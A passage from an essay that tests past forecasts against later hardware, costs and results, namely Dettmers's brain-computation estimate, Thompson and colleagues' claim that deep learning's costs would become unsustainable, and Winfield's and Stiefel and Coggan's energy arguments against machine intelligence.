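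If 10²¹ FLOP/s can reproduce everything that matters in the brain's neurons, it is enough for human-level AI, which makes it an upper bound on the computation required. Dettmers treated it as a lower bound because he had left out so much biology, but adding the proteins and genes would only increase the computation needed for the simulation, not the minimum needed to do what the neurons do.

Byrnes's number is also a guess. He put the requirement for a human-level AI at no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, by counting at most 10¹⁴ signals crossing the brain's synapses each second and allowing one operation for each. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of 2023 could run such an AI. He thought the true requirement was lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers could use the brain's methods directly instead of simulating neurons, but he offered that factor "without justification".

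Some newer evidence also supports Dettmers's picture of the neuron. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's survey, scaling this model up could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But this is again the computation needed to imitate neurons closely, and no one knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for thinking.

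### Six bits per operation

Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ operations per second is barely physically possible on the brain's 20 watts. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would let each operation erase only about six bits. An ordinary 32-bit multiplication takes in 64 bits and returns 32, so it erases about 32. Erasing that many bits per operation would take at least about 100 watts, five times what a brain uses. A reader, Dirk Bruere, put the physical limit at around 10²² operations per second and guessed that the brain was several orders of magnitude below it.

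A neuron might do the equivalent of a multiplication while erasing only one bit, which would lower the minimum power to about 3 watts. The brain would then have to run within a factor of six or seven of perfect efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes that it runs so close to the limit. Much of the brain's energy also goes into carrying signals along fibres, which moves information without erasing any. Dettmers's figure is therefore physically possible but implausible, and it leaves almost no room for the extra orders of magnitude he wanted to add for proteins and genes.

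### "Rather arrogant"

Dettmers expected people to reply that better algorithms could do the same work with less computation. He called this "rather arrogant", because nobody knew how the brain learns and so nobody could be confident of doing it with less. He also argued that natural selection should have removed nearly all the waste in the brain, since neurons need a lot of energy and animals have about as many of them as their diets can support. Humans could support more because they learned to cook.

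This is a reasonable argument that brains are efficient for something made of cells and running on 20 watts. It is weaker when applied to silicon, which has different strengths, or to tasks like writing software, which brains did not evolve to do. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, liked to point out that bird flight is very complicated and aeroplane flight fairly simple. Dettmers saw some truth in that, but asked how to decide which details matter.

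Dettmers also objected that nobody could refute the claim about better algorithms, only confirm it by finding them. That may be true, but his own claim that the job needs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s is easy to test, because one machine that does the job with less would refute it.

### The obstacles arrived, and so did the computers

Dettmers was right about most of the engineering problems. The table compares his main worries with what has happened since.

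| Obstacle | Dettmers in 2015 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Speed "almost static", with one more improvement to come from stacking chips | NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin chip reads memory about 60 times as fast as the 2015 Titan X, but does arithmetic about 650 times as fast |
| Networks | Speed doubles about every three years | Standard links between machines went from 100 to 800 gigabits a second in about ten years, or three doublings |
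| Power | The biggest hurdle, with Tianhe-2 already using 24 megawatts | Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025 |
| Transistor size | Down to a handful of atoms, with growth perhaps slowing from about 2025 | The newest transistors are still dozens of atoms long, and shrinking them has become slow and expensive |
| Chip factories | $9 billion each, rising 7–10% a year | In 2024 TSMC put three plants in Arizona at $65 billion, or about $22 billion each |

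His forecast for networks was almost exact, and memory did fall behind arithmetic. Dettmers ended his forecast by asking whether people were prepared to pay, and he underestimated how much they would spend to get around these problems. He wrote, "Try to justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer", but xAI later brought its own gas turbines to Memphis to run Colossus. Tianhe-2 cost about $390 million, while Epoch AI estimates that the hardware in Colossus had cost about $7 billion by early 2025.

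Whether computers have reached his 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s depends on how one measures them.

| Machine | Measure | FLOP/s | Compared with Dettmers's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, June 2025 | HPCG, 64-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 62,000 times too slow |
| El Capitan, June 2025 | Linpack, 64-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 600 times too slow |
| Colossus, July 2025 | Peak, 16-bit numbers | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4 times too slow |
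| First 550,000 chips for Colossus 2 | Peak, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.3 times as fast as required |

Dettmers's forecast has held up well on HPCG, the test he chose. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, was 30 times as fast on it as Tianhe-2, which means speed has doubled about every two years since 2015. At that pace, a supercomputer will reach his requirement around 2057, between his second and third dates.

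HPCG is a poor guide to AI performance. Tianhe-2 reached about 1% of its peak speed on it, and Dettmers expected neural networks to do worse, but in 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips at once and kept them at around 40% of their peak. Peak speed with 16-bit numbers is therefore a much better guide. By that measure, the largest AI clusters probably passed 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026. Elon Musk announced in July 2025 that the first 550,000 chips for Colossus 2 would start going online within weeks, but xAI doesn't publish how many are working at any time. With 8-bit numbers, half as many chips would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, all 550,000 would deliver about half of Dettmers's figure. Even so, the hardware arrived at least ten years before his earliest date and about 50 years before his preferred one.

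### What a current model uses

The leading companies don't say how large their models are, so one can only estimate how much computation the models use. A model that used a trillion parameters for each token, about 30 times as many as Kimi K2, would need roughly 2 × 10¹² operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone can read, it would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, plus some extra for long documents. This is about a five-millionth of Dettmers's requirement. A thousand copies working together would need about one five-thousandth of it.

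Counting the computation used in training doesn't close the gap either. If Dettmers's estimate of 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s were right, a person's brain would do as much computation in 47 minutes as the whole training of Kimi K2 required.

Current models can't do everything a brain can, so they don't show how much computation matching one would take, but they can do much of what Dettmers had in mind. In the post he described looking out of his window at plants he couldn't name and still knowing roughly how much water and sun they needed and how they would feel to the touch. He wrote that deep learning "will not do this for quite some time". In later replies to readers he added that no algorithm could tell whether a situation was dangerous or funny, and that translating poetry or even recipes was far out of reach. An ordinary chatbot can now advise on watering a plant from a photograph, explain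 why a picture is funny, and translate recipes, though it has never touched a plant and its translations of poems are uneven. If these abilities needed anything like 10²¹ FLOP/s, no company could offer them to millions of people at once.

His requirement was therefore far too high for most intellectual work, though it may be reasonable for simulating neurons in detail. His conclusion about a singularity can't be judged yet because the century has 74 years left.

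About five years after the post, Dettmers still held that human-level AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", commenting on the forum LessWrong as tim_dettmers. He meant an AI that makes no silly mistakes, a stricter standard than doing better than people on average. He expected at most two more orders of magnitude before physical limits stopped progress. If he meant processing power, computers have already exceeded that. Microsoft's 2020 machine for OpenAI had 10,000 graphics chips and a peak of about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and five years later Colossus was more than 200 times as fast. His next attempt, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), relied instead on the claim that the hardware has stopped improving.

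## Thompson and colleagues, 2020: deep learning will cost too much to keep improving

Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, started from AI's past results, whereas Dettmers and the critics before him mostly started from the brain. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had been breaking records since 2012, and he and three colleagues wanted to know how much computation those records had taken. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues concluded in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

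Thompson and colleagues made no claim about human-level AI. They predicted that either researchers would find much more efficient methods or progress would slow. Others drew the wider conclusion. *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, inferred that AI was further from being able to cause a global catastrophe than its achievements suggested. The technology site VentureBeat ran the headline *MIT researchers warn that deep learning is approaching computational limits*.

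### Why smaller errors are expensive

The theoretical argument has two steps. A model that learns from n examples makes errors that shrink, at best, in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting the error by a factor of f therefore takes f² times as many examples. Deep-learning models also usually had more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than examples, so the parameters have to grow along with the data. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, which gives

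f² × f² = f⁴.

A tenfold improvement would therefore take at least 10,000 times as much computation.

Thompson and his colleagues blamed the flexibility of neural networks for this. In one simulation, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model given only those 10 needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy. A model given all 1,000 needed 1,500 examples, or 175 with a technique that favours simple explanations. The flexible model needs more data, but it works even when no expert can say in advance which factors matter.

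Current language models don't fit one of the paper's assumptions, because they train on far more words than they have parameters. But the most efficient way to improve them is still to increase both in proportion, so computation grows with the square of the data.

### Fitting error against computation

Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on five tasks: labelling photographs, finding objects in them, answering questions about a text, picking out names in text, and translating. Few papers reported the computation used, so the group relied on two substitutes. One was the number of operations the network needs to process a single input. The other, "hardware burden", was the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time.

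They then fitted the equation

log(1/error) = α + β log(computation),

which makes computation proportional to (1/error)^k, with k = 1/β. Their main test was ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. There β was 0.11, so k was about 9, with a 95% confidence range of 7 to 13.9. Halving the error doubles 1/error, so it multiplies the computation by

2⁹ = 512.

The theoretical minimum, a fourth power, would multiply it by only 16.

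That 9 describes the computation needed to process one picture, not to train the model. By hardware burden, k was about 14, and halving the error took 16,000 times as much computation. The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* extended the search to 1,527 papers and counted all the operations in training. It gave k as 12.5 in the text and 12.1 in the table of results, so halving the error would take 4,400 to 5,800 times as much computation.

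The exponents for hardware burden moved a lot between the two versions.

| Task | k in 2020 | k in 2022 | Computation to halve the error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | about 14 | 10.8 | 1,800 times |
| Answering questions (SQuAD) | 7.7 | 10.5 | 1,400 times |
| Finding objects (COCO) | about 50 | 16.0 | 66,000 times |
| Picking out names (CoNLL) | about 50 | 37.2 | 160 billion times |
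| Translation, English to French | about 50 | no reliable estimate | – |

The instability isn't surprising, since the 2022 estimates for question answering and named-entity recognition come from 12 models each, compared with about 100 for ImageNet. The confidence range for named-entity recognition runs from 20 to 200.

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a more basic objection in the comments on the Alignment Forum post. Other researchers had already run controlled experiments in which they trained the same kind of network at many sizes, and the 2020 paper ignored these in favour of "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". The 2022 revision does discuss such experiments, but argues that they can make scaling look too easy. If a design works badly when it is small, its error falls quickly as it grows, but this is weak evidence of how low the error can get. One family of networks,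 NASNet, improved so fast with size (k was 5.3) that its trend implied a large enough version would reach an error of 6.85%, lower than any real model's.

A controlled experiment misses the improvement that comes from new ideas. But a fit to all published models includes many that weren't built to break records, so its slope may not show how much more computing power a new record would take.

### The projected bills

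The group extended the fitted lines to lower error rates and converted the required computation into financial cost and carbon dioxide emissions, using the prices of existing hardware. The table shows some of the 2022 projections, which the group rounded to powers of ten. The last column uses an alternative curve that fitted the data about as well, in which computation grows exponentially as the error falls.

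| Test | Error rate | FLOP | Carbon dioxide (pounds) | Cost | Cost on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9% (record at the time) | 10²³ | 10⁵ | $1 million | $10 million |
| ImageNet | 5% | 10²⁶ | 10⁸ | $1 billion | $100 trillion |
| ImageNet | 1% | 10³³ | 10¹⁶ | $10¹⁶ | $10⁷⁵ |
| COCO | 30% | 10²³ | 10⁶ | $1 million | $100 million |
| SQuAD | 2% | 10²⁹ | 10¹¹ | $1 trillion | $10³⁴ |
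| CoNLL | 2% | 10³⁹ | 10²² | $10²² | $10⁴⁴ |

Reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet would cost either as much as a large office tower or about as much as the world produces in a year, depending on which of two similar-looking curves one uses.

The best-known projection comes from an earlier article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It extrapolated the trend to a 5% error rate by 2025 and estimated that training such a model would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. A year later, the revision put the cost of reaching the same error rate at $1 billion.

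The ninth-power rule that the article used to explain the projected cost doesn't produce that cost. In 2020 the record error was 11.5%, and the paper estimated that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation. An exponent (k) of 9 gives a factor of 1,800. A factor of 100,000 requires a k of about 14, which is the hardware figure. The 2022 version started from a record of 9.0% and a k of 10.8, which gives a factor of only 567.

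The article warned that such long extrapolations are imprecise and said that researchers would change course before paying such sums. Even so, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, a 2022 survey of ways to make training more efficient, repeated the forecast that error would fall to 5% by 2025 and that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

### What happened on the same tests

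Google set three of the ImageNet records around this time. The table counts operations as if the chips ran at peak speed, so the real numbers are lower.

| Model | Error | Training | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyStudent, 2019 | 11.6% | About 1,000 third-generation Google AI chips for 6 days | 6.5 × 10²² |
| Meta Pseudo Labels, 2020 | 9.8% | About 1,000 third-generation chips for 11 days | 1.2 × 10²³ |
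| CoCa, 2022 | 9.0% | 2,048 fourth-generation chips for 5 days | 2.4 × 10²³ |

Cutting the error rate from 11.6% to 9.0% should have taken 35 times as much computation if k was 14, or ten times as much if it was 9. It took about four times as much, which implies a k of about 5. Three models are too few to estimate k reliably, and Google also used more data each time. But for these records, computation rose nearly as slowly as the theory allows, and the last record cost about $1 million.

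The prediction failed even more clearly for object detection. The record error on COCO was 46.7% in the 2020 paper and 38.7% in the 2022 revision. With k around 50, that improvement should have taken 12,000 times as much computation. The revision estimates that the better result cost about $100,000, so at that ratio the earlier record would have cost less than ten dollars.

Progress on ImageNet nearly stopped after 2022. Google got the error rate down to 8.9% in 2023, and no widely reported result has come close to 5%. At a 2024 conference, Gabriel Manso, another of the paper's four authors, was still extrapolating the trend to 5% in 2026 and 3% in 2029 (Gill 2024, *CCC @ AAAS*). The forecast that errors would stop falling on trend was right, but cost was probably not the main reason. Companies have since spent far more than $1 billion on AI, and they could have spent it on ImageNet.

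ImageNet had too many labelling mistakes to measure much further progress. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in its validation set, the pictures used for scoring, were wrong. A model that recognised every picture correctly would therefore score an error of roughly 6%, and could reach 5% only by reproducing some of the labellers' mistakes. The question-answering test has a similar problem. People gave exactly the expected answer 82.3% of the time, an error of 17.7%, and by 2022 the best model had reached 9.4%. The enormous projected cost of reaching 2% is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to build a model that understands text.

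### One model for many tasks

The projections estimate the cost of training a separate model for each test. The 2021 article also discussed training a single system on varied data to handle many tasks, but said that this promise remained "far from being realized". As evidence, it cited results on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing ordinary objects from odd angles and in odd places. Image-recognition systems that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet.

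OpenAI had already made progress on this problem. In January 2021 it released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples, which matched a standard network trained on all of them. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3%, compared with 32.6% for the standard network.

In this approach, called pretraining, a company trains a large model once on general data, then adapts it to particular tasks with little or no further training. Pretraining went furthest in language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs when its instructions included a few examples. Thompson and his colleagues mentioned GPT-3 as a warning about cost. OpenAI had spent more than $4 million on training it, then found a mistake and couldn't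 afford to start again. But because they wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers, their statistics left out models that generate text, where most of the money in AI was about to go.

Pretraining makes larger training budgets affordable because one model can be used for many tasks. A developer wouldn't spend $1 billion just to cut the error rate on one set of photographs by four percentage points, but it could earn that much back from the many customers of a model that programs, translates and reads X-rays.

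### How fast the methods improve

The 2020 paper did allow for algorithmic progress. When the group added time to the equation, three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. Neither the fit to computation alone nor the projected costs separate out this effect.

It makes a large difference to the wait. With time in the equation, the 2022 version puts k at 15.5, so halving the error with unchanged methods takes 46,000 times as much computation. But methods improve by a factor of about 2.15 a year on the group's own estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year and the growth in investment at 2.5 times. On a constant budget, the wait is

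log(46,000) / log(2.15 × 1.5) ≈ 9 years.

If the budget also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the time needed to halve the error drops to about five years, which is close to the actual pace. By 2018, NASNet-A had halved the error of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and CoCa nearly halved it again by 2022.

Other measurements of progress in image recognition are similar. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to train a model to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computation needed for a given ImageNet score halves every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months (cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, equivalent to a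 2.7-fold reduction a year (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024).

Estimates for recent models are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This includes better training data, which may account for most of the gain, and the extra training that companies give a model after pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to match another model's level falls once that model has reached it. Matching a level is easier than setting a record because a developer can copy methods that work and train on a stronger model's answers.

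Thompson later co-authored *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9, because their effects overlapped.

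The big gains came from two changes that improve efficiency more as models get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. By Epoch AI's reading of these experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The other was the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Gundlach's team could account for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The exact shares are uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the team extrapolated to 10²³.

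If this is right, algorithmic progress is partly a result of spending more on computation, and it would slow if that spending stopped growing. The 2020 paper mentioned in one sentence that better algorithms might themselves require more computing power, a point that has probably received too little attention.

### What frontier training costs now

Thompson and his colleagues were right that computation would keep driving progress and that training would become far more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $490 million to train in 2025, more than a hundred times what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3 five years earlier. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run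 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected even higher costs. He predicted training runs of close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion in the following two years, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Estimates based on public information haven't reached those levels. Epoch AI itself forecast runs above $1 billion for 2027.

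The final training run is only a small part of the cost of a new model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and other research. Total budgets have grown faster than the cost of single runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The estimate includes the cost of serving customers.

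The $100 billion projection works out to 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. Grok 4's training got about 10¹⁸ per dollar, so the 10²⁸ operations projected for 5% error on ImageNet would have cost about $10 billion in 2025. Anthropic now spends that much in three months. Grok 4's training also used five times as much computation as the 2022 version's estimate for the same target.

Training a single model has not yet emitted as much carbon dioxide as the paper forecast. Training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If gas turbines supplied all of it, they emitted roughly 140,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 3% of what New York City emits in a month.

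The premise that progress depends heavily on computation has held up well, but the exponents have not. The conclusion has been wrong so far, at least if "unsustainable" meant that costs would soon stop progress. Methods did become much more efficient, as the group said they would have to, but companies also paid for far more computation. In his 2024 talk, Manso made the better-supported prediction that only a handful of very rich companies would be able to compete. The forecasts discussed later cover whether those companies can keep increasing their spending.

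### Are the returns diminishing?

In one sense, the returns to computation have always been diminishing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into a single scale of capability and found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Each equal step up the scale therefore requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. If that factor is ten, one step takes ten times the original computation, two steps take a hundred times, and three take a thousand times.

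*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) studies language models and reaches a conclusion much like Thompson's. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, and finds that shared algorithmic progress and individual companies' private techniques contributed only modestly. Better methods matter most below the frontier, where they let developers match existing abilities with less computation.

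Progress per year has nevertheless sped up. Since early 2024 the best models have gained about 15.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, up from 8.2 before, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier AI Capability Growth Has Nearly Doubled in Pace Since Early 2024*. The points on such an index are partly a matter of definition, so a doubled rate doesn't mean that models became useful twice as fast. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising costs have stalled the field. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training computation, which a curve fitted to computation alone could not have predicted. It thinks better data is the most likely explanation.

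## Stiefel and Coggan, 2023: superintelligence would need more energy than civilisation has

Thompson and his colleagues extrapolated from AI's own results. Two other estimates scale up figures from biology, and both totals exceed the energy humanity can supply. The first concerns artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, tests them and mutates the best to make the next generation. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that this might produce human-level AI and then something better. Researchers would not need to understand intelligence to use this method. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, suspected that it would take far too much energy.

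### Winfield's bill for evolution

Winfield (2014), in *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, put the total at 100,000 exajoules (an exajoule, or EJ, is 10¹⁸ joules). Humanity used 539 EJ in 2010, so this is about 200 years' supply. The blog post summarised a conference paper of the same year, which uses the formula

E = g × p × e,

where g is the number of generations, p is the number of individuals in each, and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one of them.

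Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, started from an experiment of a kind roboticists already ran. Evolving a controller of about 100 artificial neurons for a simple robot might take 100 simulated robots and 1,000 generations. A PC could do this in ten hours using about 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per robot. Winfield treated the controller as roughly equal to the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 5,000 synapses. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so he expected each test to take at least 10¹⁰ times as much energy, which he put at 0.1 EJ. He then multiplied by a million to account for the population, the generations, the other species that would have to co-evolve, and the failed runs.

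Winfield seems to have counted the population and the generations twice. The 0.1 EJ is almost exactly 10¹⁰ times the energy of the whole ten-hour run, which already includes 100 robots and 1,000 generations. The same multiplications starting from 90 joules per robot give 0.9 EJ, or about 15 hours of the world's energy use. This estimate is no better, because a million tests would probably be far too few to evolve a human-level mind. But the answer depends almost entirely on a factor that he guessed.

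Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution had used. His upper bound is all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured, 5.7 × 10¹² EJ. His lower bound of 8,000 EJ counts only the food of our direct ancestors, in seven stages from single cells to hominids, though the numbers in his table multiply out to about 790 EJ. The true figure depends on how much of the rest of life was necessary for humans to evolve, which he thought nobody could know.

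Developers avoided this energy use by training with gradient descent. An evolutionary program gets one score from each test. Gradient descent calculates how much every number in a network contributed to the error and adjusts them all, using about three times the computation of running the network once. To get the same information by changing one number at a time, a developer would have to run a trillion-number model like Kimi K2 a trillion times. Evolution doesn't test every change separately, so its disadvantage is smaller than that, but still large. Training Grok 4 took about 0.001 EJ, roughly a 90-millionth of Winfield's total.

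Language models learn from text written by people, so much of their ability depends on energy that natural evolution has already used and developers don't have to use again. Winfield was arguing only against artificial evolution, and he listed designing an AI and reverse-engineering the brain as alternatives. Nobody has evolved a human-level AI from scratch, so his conclusion still holds, although his figure gives it little support.

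Winfield later made a broader conjecture in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, that simulating a complex system such as a person always takes more energy than the system itself uses. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He calculated that Lee burned 170 Calories in a two-hour game and that AlphaGo used 50,000 times as much energy, which works out to an average of about five megawatts. A year after that match, AlphaGo Zero, running on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, beat the same version of AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. The conjecture may well be true of faithful simulations, but it doesn't apply to Go programs because they don't simulate Go players.

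### The Erasi equation

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California also used brain simulation to estimate how much energy machine intelligence would need. They assumed that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing computation as complex as the brain's at the same rate. They based their energy estimate on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain.

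They scaled this up by the number of neurons. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulation, so simulating one would take 2.7 megawatts. They assumed that a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse's, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts. They divided this by the 12 watts they allowed for a human brain, then multiplied by 30,000 so that the simulation would run in real time, and concluded that a brain is 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient as a computer. This is four times the correct figure, because they gave the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10⁸ when it is 2.25 × 10⁸.

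Their "Erasi equation" (for Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence) is

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of one brain, 12 watts, and f is its advantage in efficiency. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, for which they used the whole world population of 8 billion. The last term, s, is how far the machine must surpass them. They set it at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The equation then gives

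12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts,

which is about 2% of the power of the Sun. If the machine only has to surpass one person, G is 1 and the answer is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan stated in their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, that energy use "will prevent" a superintelligence on present-day chips. In the milder published version, they called it "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" with current computer architectures. They didn't think superintelligence was impossible in principle, and suggested that machines made of organic molecules might achieve it.

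The argument would also rule out human-level AI on current chips. With G and s both set to 1, the estimate is still 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 270 times American capacity. The published abstract also describes a barrier to "any artificial general intelligence system".

### What it costs to simulate a brain

Other simulations give very different values for f. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) reports that simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team connected the neurons at random because it only wanted to test the software. According to Gizmodo, the whole machine needed 9.89 megawatts. Scaling the simulation up to a human brain's 100 trillion synapses and running it 2,400 times faster, in real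 time, would take about 230 gigawatts.

IBM's 2012 simulation on Sequoia already had about that many synapses, but it ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. Sequoia drew about eight megawatts, so a machine would need 12 gigawatts to run the simulation in real time. IBM's Modha (2014) compared that figure with the brain's 20 watts in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*. EEJournal attributed to IBM a much lower estimate of about 100 megawatts for a computer of comparable complexity.

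Modha was introducing TrueNorth, a chip with a million simple artificial neurons that ran on 70 milliwatts. IBM hoped to build a rack of 4,096 chips that would have a trillion synapses and draw about four kilowatts. A hundred of these racks would have as many synapses as a brain and draw 400 kilowatts.

Ordinary simulations now use much less energy too. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected results for a standard model of the roughly 100,000 neurons beneath one square millimetre of the cortex's surface. In 2018 the least efficient system used about 10 microjoules each time a signal reached a synapse. By 2023 the best used 0.048 microjoules and ran 20 times faster than real time. At that efficiency, simulating 100 trillion synapses that each receive one signal a second would take about five megawatts. A whole brain would need more, because signals would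 have to travel between many more machines.

| Machine | What it simulates | Speed | Power for a human brain in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's supercomputer | 10 million detailed neurons | 30,000 times slower than life | 81 TW |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion simple neurons | 2,400 times slower | 230 GW |
| Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion simple neurons | 1,500 times slower | 12 GW |
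| A cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips, 2023 | About 100,000 simple neurons | 20 times faster | 5 MW |
| TrueNorth racks, as planned in 2014 | 4 billion very simple neurons per rack | Real time | 400 kW |

The figure in the top row, which corrects Stiefel and Coggan's arithmetic, is 200 million times the one in the bottom row, mostly because of differences in how much biology the programmers included and how well the hardware suited the job. Stiefel and Coggan would reject every row but the first, because they thought simple model neurons "will certainly not suffice". They called their own figure a lower bound, since Blue Brain leaves out a lot of chemistry. Like Dettmers in 2015, they mistook what it takes to copy a mechanism for the minimum needed to do its job.

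### Does an AI have to do the same computation?

Stiefel and Coggan expected this objection. They agreed that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure but said that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They thought leaving out the precise biology might save a factor of a thousand, which would reduce the problem without solving it. By their own numbers, though, that saving would solve much of the problem, because a thousandth of 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts is less than the 1.2 × 10¹² watts that American power stations can generate. With the arithmetic corrected, a machine three times as intelligent as one person would need 240 gigawatts, about a fifth of that capacity, which would be absurdly expensive but physically possible.

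A more serious problem is that Stiefel and Coggan described f as comparing brains with chips "running AI algorithms", when Blue Brain's chips were running a simulation of a mouse. Hausfather's coding agents, which are actual AI, averaged about 375 watts over a working day. On the corrected figures, matching one human brain takes 81 terawatts, so those agents would have been doing about a 200-billionth of a person's thinking. The agents can't do everything Hausfather can, but they carry out large data analyses, so that fraction is hard to believe.

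Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper, but Sandberg had already made the main objection when he answered Krauss. He argued that an AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does, and added that anyone who wants a reassuring reason why something can't happen needs one "tighter than energy estimates".

Stiefel and Coggan dismissed clever algorithms as not robust, flexible or adaptable, and classed writing text as success in a limited domain, like finding a way through a maze. That view was fairly common in 2023, but it is much harder to hold now that the same models write, program and prove new theorems. One can still deny that this is real intelligence, but then the energy estimate no longer limits what machines can do.

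### Eight billion brains

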